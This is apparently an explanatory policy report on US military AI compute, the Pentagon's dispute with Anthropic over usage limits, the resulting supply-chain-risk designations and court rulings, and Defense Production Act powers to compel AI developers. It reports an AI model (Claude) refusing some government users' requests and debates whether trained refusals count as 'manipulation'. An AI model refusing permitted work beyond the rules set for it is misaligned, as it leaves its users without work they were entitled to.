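American companies own enough AI chips that the armed forces could probably meet their needs even if no more arrived. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were operating. Three million military users with agents running all day would need the equivalent of 230,000 to 1.4 million H100s, or 1.4 to 9 per cent of the operating total. If that total has since grown to 2.6 times its earlier size, the share falls to between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent.

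The government might not have to take chips from the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates, with more uncertainty than usual, that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran smaller models, or systems that choose what people see online. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that about half of its capacity ran the software that selects posts and advertisements. Turning that software off would free most of the capacity needed in the largest military case, but would shut down Meta's main business. Ownership is also concentrated enough to make negotiations quick, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold 71 per cent of the world's AI capacity.

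These chips are already in use, however, and few of them are in buildings approved for classified work. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a general shortage soon if present trends continue, especially for agents that work through long documents. In peacetime the companies could, within a few months, replace any chips the military took, but they could not do so during a long war over Taiwan, when each chip lost to an attack or a fault would shrink the reserve.

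Anthropic and OpenAI used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and their share is growing. In one illustration by Epoch AI, it rises from 20 per cent to about 80 per cent within five years if they keep growing a third faster than the industry. The later a war came, the harder it would be for the government to find capacity without taking it from the companies whose models it wanted to run.

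## The dispute over who sets limits on military use

Even a military with enough chips depends on developers' terms for the models it runs on them. From late 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed those terms. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, an American company, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could do so.

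### From negotiation to ban

Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From the start, they had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. For about two years the Pentagon did not treat either ban as a security problem.

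In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, politely traded emails and draft wording from December to early March.

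The dispute was harsher in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, and news reports quoted him rejecting models "that won't allow you to fight wars". That same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

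At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to both the military and Anthropic, to choose between them. Several civilian agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The Iran war started the next morning, while Claude was still running on military systems.

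Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each under a different statute. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's case

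The Pentagon's argument starts with accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers can face trial for breaking them, whereas a company's usage policy reflects the judgement of a few unelected executives. If every supplier added its own rules, a commander would need to know which company's model each system used and what that company currently allowed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

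The Pentagon's practical argument, that the limits would have interfered with operations, is stronger. A ban on autonomous weapons is hard to apply in borderline cases, such as a missile attack that leaves no time for a person to approve each interception. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No armed force could plan operations that depended on such a call. If his account is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best evidence for its argument.

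Anthropic also trains values into Claude, so a limit might affect how the model behaves as well as what the contract allows. The appeals court in Washington accepted this concern. Its majority wrote that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A customer can sue over a broken contract later, but a lawsuit can't undo the harm if a ship's defences fail to fire.

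The Pentagon's other main example is weaker. During a military operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in it, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, and the California record shows no attempt by the company to stop it.

### Anthropic's case

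Anthropic's two exceptions rest on different grounds. On autonomous weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do. He told Michael that the limits were based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. If a later model passed tests that both sides accepted, Anthropic would have little reason left to refuse this use.

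A better model would make the surveillance problem worse. The law restricts what the government may collect about Americans, but it puts far fewer limits on what the government may infer by combining records it already holds or can buy. Doing that for millions of people once took more analysts than any agency had. Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to obey the law offers people little protection from such surveillance. He also warned that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

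Anthropic's refusal did not amount to a veto over military operations, because the company could not see the military's prompts or switch off a deployed model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the move took seven months, so an established supplier's refusal constrains the military more than Anthropic's argument suggests.

Both positions are reasonable. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have taken the ordinary commercial remedy of ending the contract and buying from someone else. Most of the litigation therefore concerns the punishment and leaves open who should set the limits.

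### Michael's wider complaint

Michael has since described Anthropic's terms as much broader. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he said they bar "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", and asked who is in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

That does not match Anthropic's offer in the negotiations, where only the two exceptions remained in dispute. US forces also used Claude inside the Maven Smart System throughout the Iran war, which is battlefield management by any ordinary definition. In June, Amodei said that even if Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike, that use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

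Michael may have had other terms in mind. Anthropic's earlier military policy evidently contained more restrictions, since the company agreed to drop most of them, and the California court did not list them all. A contractor that buys the ordinary commercial version also accepts a stricter policy than the Pentagon's. The D.C. Circuit notes in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. A missile manufacturer on commercial terms could therefore have grounds for complaint. But in his March memorandum, Michael called the risk unacceptable for other reasons: terms stricter than the law, the supposed approval role, hostility in the press and the question about the operation.

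### Two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon used two statutes that look alike and differ in a few decisive words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
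| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), the only court that may |
| Outcome so far | Struck down, August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 2026 |

Both statutes require the secretary to find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither lets the secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. The government conceded in California that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that part of his order, though he never withdrew it.

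### The California rulings

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire Anthropic's competitors by lawful means.

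On 27 August Judge Lin gave summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The first ground was free speech. Amodei's public comments concerned a matter of public importance, and Lin found that they were a substantial reason for the punishment. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had raised no supply-chain concern before the argument became public.

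She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by blacklisting it without warning. The memorandum relied on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and with notice the company could have corrected this in a letter.

Lin held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary and does not apply to a supplier that openly disputes contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The record contained no evidence that anyone had considered a milder measure. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked authority to tell agencies to stop using a product.

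The hardest question in the case is whether the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its speech or for refusing the contract term, since the two happened together. Michael's "very close" email supports both answers. It weakens the security argument, because officials who feared sabotage would hardly have been days from signing a contract. But it also suggests that accepting the wording would have ended the dispute, which points to the refusal as the cause. Lin concluded that the government was willing to make a quiet deal after a public punishment, which fits the evidence but requires some inference about motive.

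### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

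At the argument on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Her two colleagues were more worried about the technology. Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In June the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request to reconsider.

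Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September. Because § 4713 covers "any person", they did not need to find that an adversary was involved. They read "otherwise manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, even without a bad motive. Training Claude to decline certain tasks therefore met the definition. They pointed out that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and that the question about the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

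They rejected the free-speech claim because, in their view, the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not to its support for AI regulation. They found no due process violation because the Pentagon had promptly notified the company and let it contest the decision afterwards. Any missing steps were harmless, they concluded, because taking them would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

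Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority has the stronger argument on one point. Congress chose "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in 2010, and a court should assume the change was meaningful. Its reading of "manipulate" is harder to defend. Every supplier arranges how its product works, and many products have limits that some official would like to remove. If neither motive nor secrecy matters, the main remaining restraint is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure would suffice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking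 for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

The factual support also looks weaker in the California record. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude. Amodei had already said he had no objection to the operation that supposedly left the Pentagon in doubt.

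### Which designation stands

The § 4713 designation is in force. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, and contractors should treat the ban as an active legal requirement, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. The § 3252 designation is void, and a permanent injunction covers the wider measures. A defence contractor can therefore use Claude for its commercial customers but not on a Pentagon contract.

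Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (en banc). It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). In the latest known step, the government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

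The administration is divided over Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had to reaffirm the blacklist in early September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other parts of the government have worked with the company on Mythos.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (for xAI) later signed agreements for classified networks, but the terms differ more than his statement implies. One company's agreement includes extra terms on human oversight and constitutional rights, the same subjects as Anthropic's two exceptions.

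The wording differs in substance. Anthropic's terms forbid some uses even when they are legal. A clause about constitutional rights mostly repeats a duty the government already has, and "oversight" could mean watching a system work without approving each strike. The protection would shrink if the courts or the Pentagon read the law more narrowly.

The two approaches differ more in enforcement. Under "lawful use" wording, the Pentagon's lawyers decide first whether a use is allowed, and the developer may never learn about it. Anthropic's limits had the same weakness in practice, but if the company learned of a breach, it could complain, sue or withhold the next model.

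OpenAI may have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", and if that layer can block a request on a classified network, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a power that Anthropic never had. Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he wrote it within hours of Anthropic losing the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the government has redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract.

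OpenAI also says it rejected a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Its military models presumably still decline some tasks. The D.C. Circuit's definition of "manipulate" would therefore cover them too, so OpenAI is safe from designation only as long as the Pentagon trusts it.

### Effects on Anthropic and its competitors

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, so the loss it projected was at least ten times as large. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

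Anthropic has still done well. Its November share listing was the largest on record, and the shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day (Adevărul). They fell back towards the offer price the next morning. Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk on television that morning, but the shares had already dropped before trading opened. By its own estimate, exclusion has cost Anthropic billions in missed business, though the March injunction prevented much of the harm it had feared. A smaller developer, or one with more defence customers, might not have survived until the injunction.

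That makes the case a warning to other developers. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives those members more reason to worry. The Pentagon also has eight suppliers, which further weakens each one's position. A developer gains some leverage once its model is embedded in military systems, as Claude's slow removal showed. The best time to negotiate limits may therefore be after the Pentagon depends on the product, which gives the Pentagon an obvious reason to settle every term before then.

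Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. It was one of 15 outside briefs in the company's favour, while one supported the government. Google had given up Project Maven after its employees protested, but it signed its agreement for classified networks seven weeks after the brief. Employees can still leave or refuse to work on a project, but there is little sign that they changed their companies' terms.

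### Limits set by Congress

Each side's best argument supports legislation by Congress. The Pentagon says that law, not a vendor, should govern the military, and Anthropic says that surveillance law has a gap. A statute could satisfy both, and it would work better than a contract because a limit in one company's terms stops applying when the customer changes supplier. By October the Pentagon had replaced Claude, and Anthropic's two exceptions no longer restrained it. A statute would cover every developer's model, including open models that the military runs itself, and the defence secretary could not rewrite it as he can a directive. Congressional committees can also examine classified programmes that a developer cannot see.

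Legislating would still be difficult. A ban on autonomous weapons would have to define them without outlawing missile defences that must react in seconds, and that definition may not suit next year's models. A surveillance law would have to regulate the analysis of data as well as its collection. Congress also does not always use the oversight powers it has. Under § 3252, the secretary must explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices without this explanation, and the committees did not ask for more information.

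Congress has so far done little that directly addresses military use. The two supply-chain statutes it wrote concern purchasing, and a Senate bill would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Incident reports would show lawmakers where models fail but would not settle which uses are acceptable. A much smaller change would be to replace "any person" with "an adversary" in § 4713, which would protect a developer that bargains openly and leave the question of limits for later. Either kind of law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

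## Legal powers to compel AI companies

Unlike a private customer, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms may be able to order the supplier to deliver. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the first months of the Korean War. He blacklisted the company instead, so no court has had to decide how much the government can demand of an AI developer under the Act. The Act clearly gives the military priority over other customers for a model that a developer already sells. The government's legal case is weaker for larger demands, and weakest for a demand that the developer hand over the model's weights.

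### What the Defense Production Act allows

As Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, explains, the Act's drafters had steel and tanks in mind, but Congress has since widened it to cover critical technologies, and it applies to AI. Baker is a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Six of the Act's powers matter here:

| Power | What the government can do | Example | Survives if the Act expires? |
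|---|---|---|---|
| Priority-rated orders | Make a company fill a defence order before its other orders | About 300,000 Pentagon contracts a year | No |
| Compelled acceptance | Make a capable company accept a defence contract | Disputed for products the company doesn't make | No |
| Allocation | Decide who receives scarce materials, services or facilities | Rationing of aluminium and copper in the Korean War | No |
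| Production funding | Lend, guarantee loans, buy or subsidise to expand supply | A $400 million stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | No |
| Information gathering | Demand reports and records, with a subpoena if necessary | Reports on AI training under President Biden | No |
| Voluntary agreements | Let competitors plan together without breaking antitrust law | Medical supplies in 2020, munitions in 2026 | Yes |

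The Pentagon gives a priority order one of two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of commercial work, and a DX order, which the defense secretary or the deputy secretary must approve, goes ahead of both commercial work and DO orders. A contractor can pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so an order to a developer could also bind the cloud company whose chips it rents. A company that breaks a civilian contract to fill a rated order does not owe the customer damages. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, and up to a year in prison, which its executives would care about.

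The government has used its allocation power much less often. Baker found almost no use of it since the Korean War, apart from designating airliners for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, also counts the redirection of medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither gives an example involving computing.

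The government has recently relied heavily on production funding, which does not compel companies to act. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, most of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that one recent recipient is a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Grabow complains that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidise favoured industries. For AI, the money could pay for electrical transformers or chip packaging.

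In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this overreach, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. The order is a useful precedent for the government because it makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, although requiring a company to file reports is far milder than requiring it to supply a model.

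In a war, rival AI developers could use voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act to plan how to share chips or make their models interchangeable in military software. Trump used this part of the Act in June 2026 to let munitions companies work together on supply problems, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

The 1950 Act also contained a power to requisition property. Congress let it lapse in 1953, and nothing in the current Act replaces it.

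### Expiry and the proposed overhaul

Congress extended the Act beyond 30 September 2026, but only to 11 December. The extension is a single clause in a stopgap spending bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of early December, there was no public sign of a further extension.

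If the Act lapses, the government loses most of its powers under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that are permanent, including voluntary agreements and the protection from liability. A lapse would be awkward but not disastrous. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, and also from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush relied on older conscription and procurement laws to keep giving military orders priority.

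The proposed DPA Modernization Act would renew the powers until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by August the Senate had no counterpart bill. A June draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) appears designed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill's future has been uncertain since the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

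The bill's most important change for developers would limit when a president may use the priority powers. At present, the president need only consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This is a modest restraint, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation. The bill would also keep any government shareholding bought under the Act below 15 per cent of a company, raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, and create a subcommittee to study AI and other new technologies. The Congressional Research Service's description of the bill mentions no provision that would settle whether the Act covers usage policies, retraining or weights.

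### Serving the military first

Suppose the United States is at war with China, and a developer with a Pentagon contract runs the equivalent of a million H100 chips, nearly all for civilian customers. The Pentagon puts a priority rating on the contract and asks for 20 billion tokens a day, the reported peak in the Iran war. That would take roughly 150 chips, so few civilian customers would notice.

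The law firmly supports the government's power to have its orders filled first. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established and notes that the Pentagon already uses it for software and IT services. An AI company's best counterargument is narrow. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its "regularly established terms of sale", so the company could argue that the military would get faster service but still have to follow its usage policy.

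The law is less clear if the developer has no Pentagon contract. The Act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone capable of carrying them out. Baker thinks this could cover any new order or only new orders under existing contracts. Federal agencies take the broader view. A developer that sells the same service to the public would struggle to explain why the military alone can't buy it.

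### Reserving a share of capacity

Next, the government reserves 250,000 of the developer's chips, slightly more than the 230,000 needed to run agents all day for three million military users at 30 per cent utilisation. It could use what the Commerce Department calls a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received.

The government would rely on the Act's text, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever terms and in whatever amounts he thinks national defence requires. It could argue that a data centre is a facility and that running a model for customers is a service.

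The company could answer that taking a quarter of its capacity controls the civilian market. The Act forbids this for any "material" unless the president finds that it is scarce, that defence needs it, and that the military can't otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting civilian supply. During a chip shortage, he could probably make that finding. He might also argue that he doesn't need the finding, because computing is a service and the restriction mentions only materials.

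The Act's wording favours the government, but courts have hardly tested it. Baker calls it "broad, if not breathtaking" and suspects that its breadth makes presidents hesitate to use the Act. He wants Congress to clarify, before a crisis, how the Act applies to computing. In practice, the developer might fight harder over the price. Baker says nothing in the Act makes a company accept less than fair market value, but the method for working out that value in an emergency is opaque.

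### Dropping the usage policy

The government could demand the model without the developer's limits on its use. Rozenshtein thinks this was the most likely form of Hegseth's demand in February. The legality of such a demand depends on whether the limits are part of the product.

The government would say that a model sold with usage restrictions and one sold without them are the same product, because the weights and abilities are the same and only the contract changes. Even if the priority rules protect a seller's regular terms, the allocation power lets the president act "upon such conditions" as he chooses. The company would reply that its restrictions help define the service, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. By default, the Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply.

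That defence has two weaknesses. The Commerce Department can override the default, and Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military, which makes it harder to present any one set of terms as regularly established. Anthropic never dropped the two bans in dispute, however. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language favours the government.

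The government's position seems strongest for a model that already runs on a classified network. The order would remove a contract term whose compliance the developer can barely monitor, and it wouldn't require the developer's engineers to build anything new. But the model would still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse.

### Retraining the model

To remove those refusals, the government would have to order the developer to retrain the model. The Act's wording gives some support for such an order, because its definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. The government could also argue that developers already build special military versions of their models, such as Claude Gov, so building another is a service they already perform.

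The company would argue that the retrained model is a new product. Baker writes that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The pandemic did not settle whether the government can compel this, because General Motors and Ford helped to produce ventilators by working with companies that already made them.

The company would also cite the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It would not defeat every order, because the Defense Production Act is explicitly a law for directing industry. It would be a stronger argument against an order to retrain, because the government has to rely on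 part of a definition to justify one.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused because the government was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer". Another in California ordered Apple to help, but the FBI got into that phone by other means and dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The government would have a better legal basis against an AI developer, since the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. Rozenshtein still thinks courts may balk at making a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

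The company's most novel argument is free speech. If training decisions resemble an editor's decisions about what to print, an order to remove a model's refusals would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of online posts as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. The argument seems stronger for a public chatbot than for one used only by military staff, because few people would take a targeting assistant's output as the developer's opinion.

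A developer that has criticised the government could also argue that the order was punishment for that criticism. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges to the blacklisting disagreed about a similar claim. The law on forced retraining is unsettled, but the developer would probably have the stronger argument.

### Handing over the weights

Finally, the government might demand a copy of the weights so that it can run and alter the model itself. It could argue that the president may allocate the weights because the Act's definition of "materials" covers products and related technical information. This argument would be more persuasive if the developer already installed copies on government computers for other customers, because one more copy would then look like an existing product.

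The company has a strong argument that the allocation power does not cover its model weights, because that power decides who receives a company's output and the weights are what the company uses to produce it. Congress treated requisition as a separate power in 1950 and let it lapse three years later, so a court would be reluctant to read it into the allocation power. The power to obtain information is a poor substitute because it covers what the government needs to administer or enforce the Act, and running a model in a war goes well beyond that.

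Other laws offer the government only partial help:

- A surviving section of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over the plant of an owner who refuses. It covers articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for military use, which fits artillery shells better than a general-purpose model.
- A military procurement law lets the president seize plants that can make "necessary supplies" for the armed forces, in war or when war is imminent. Government lawyers might call a data centre a plant, but seizing the building would not supply the encryption keys or the engineers.
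- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners after he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad. He could use it to cut a developer off from foreign investors or customers, but it allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only after an attack or during hostilities.
- Federal law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission if it pays for them. It doesn't make anyone hand over a secret file.

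### The steel seizure case

Without a clear statute, the president would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, and the leading case on those powers, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, is unfavorable to him. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that a stoppage would endanger troops in combat. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to order the seizure.

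When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power. The government had not followed the Act's requisition procedure, which it considered too slow for the crisis. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow such seizures in labour disputes. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court majority held that the president's authority to seize the mills must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found it in neither.

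Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which compares the president's action with what Congress has decided:

- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the answer is uncertain and may depend on events.
- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit.

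A priority order for an existing model falls in the category of actions Congress has approved. Seizing weights is harder to classify. The government would argue that Congress has never considered the question, which would leave the president's authority uncertain. The developer would argue that Congress did consider requisition, set conditions for it and then let the power expire, so the president would be acting against its will. The developer's reading seems better, though a court might be more lenient toward the government during an actual attack.

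### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. That could cover model weights, which are valuable mostly because they are secret. Compensation does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful, but if a statute authorises the taking, the owner usually can't stop it and has to sue for payment afterwards.

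Fair payment would be hard to set because the developer would still have its own copy of the weights. If the government kept its copy secure and used it only for defence, the developer could keep selling to other customers, and fair payment might resemble a licence fee. If the weights leaked, or the government gave them to a competitor, the developer could lose a large part of its value. AI Central's *Power Moves* put Anthropic's projected valuation before its share listing at $2 trillion, nearly twice the $1.1 trillion that the Pentagon requested for its regular 2027 budget. One set of weights is worth much less than the whole company because a newer model replaces it within months.

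When setting compensation, courts generally start from what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and they consider the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. After the Second World War, the Supreme Court excluded from compensation a rise in tugboat prices caused by the government's own wartime demand. A developer could therefore expect a commercial price, without any increase caused by the military's urgent need.

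### A declared war or a new statute

A declaration of war would give the government only limited help in compelling an AI company. It would remove doubt about whether the wartime seizure laws apply, and judges tend to defer to the executive in a war. But the procurement law on seizing plants already applies when war is imminent. The Trading with the Enemy Act gives the president broad control over property in a declared war, but only if a foreign country or its nationals have an interest in it. In *Youngstown*, Justice Jackson warned that a president could not enlarge his control over domestic industry by sending troops abroad. Truman had never asked Congress to declare war, so a court could treat a declared war differently, but a declaration alone would still not authorise anyone to take a company's model weights.

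A new statute would strengthen the government's position much more. Congress could let the government requisition model weights, require developers to retrain models for the military, and set out how to calculate payment. The president would then have the strongest backing under Jackson's test, and a developer could no longer object that the authorisation was unclear. It could still demand compensation and raise its free-speech claim. Congress gave the government broad seizure powers in both world wars, and it might quickly pass a statute of this kind for AI after an attack on the United States.

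### Why a threat can be enough

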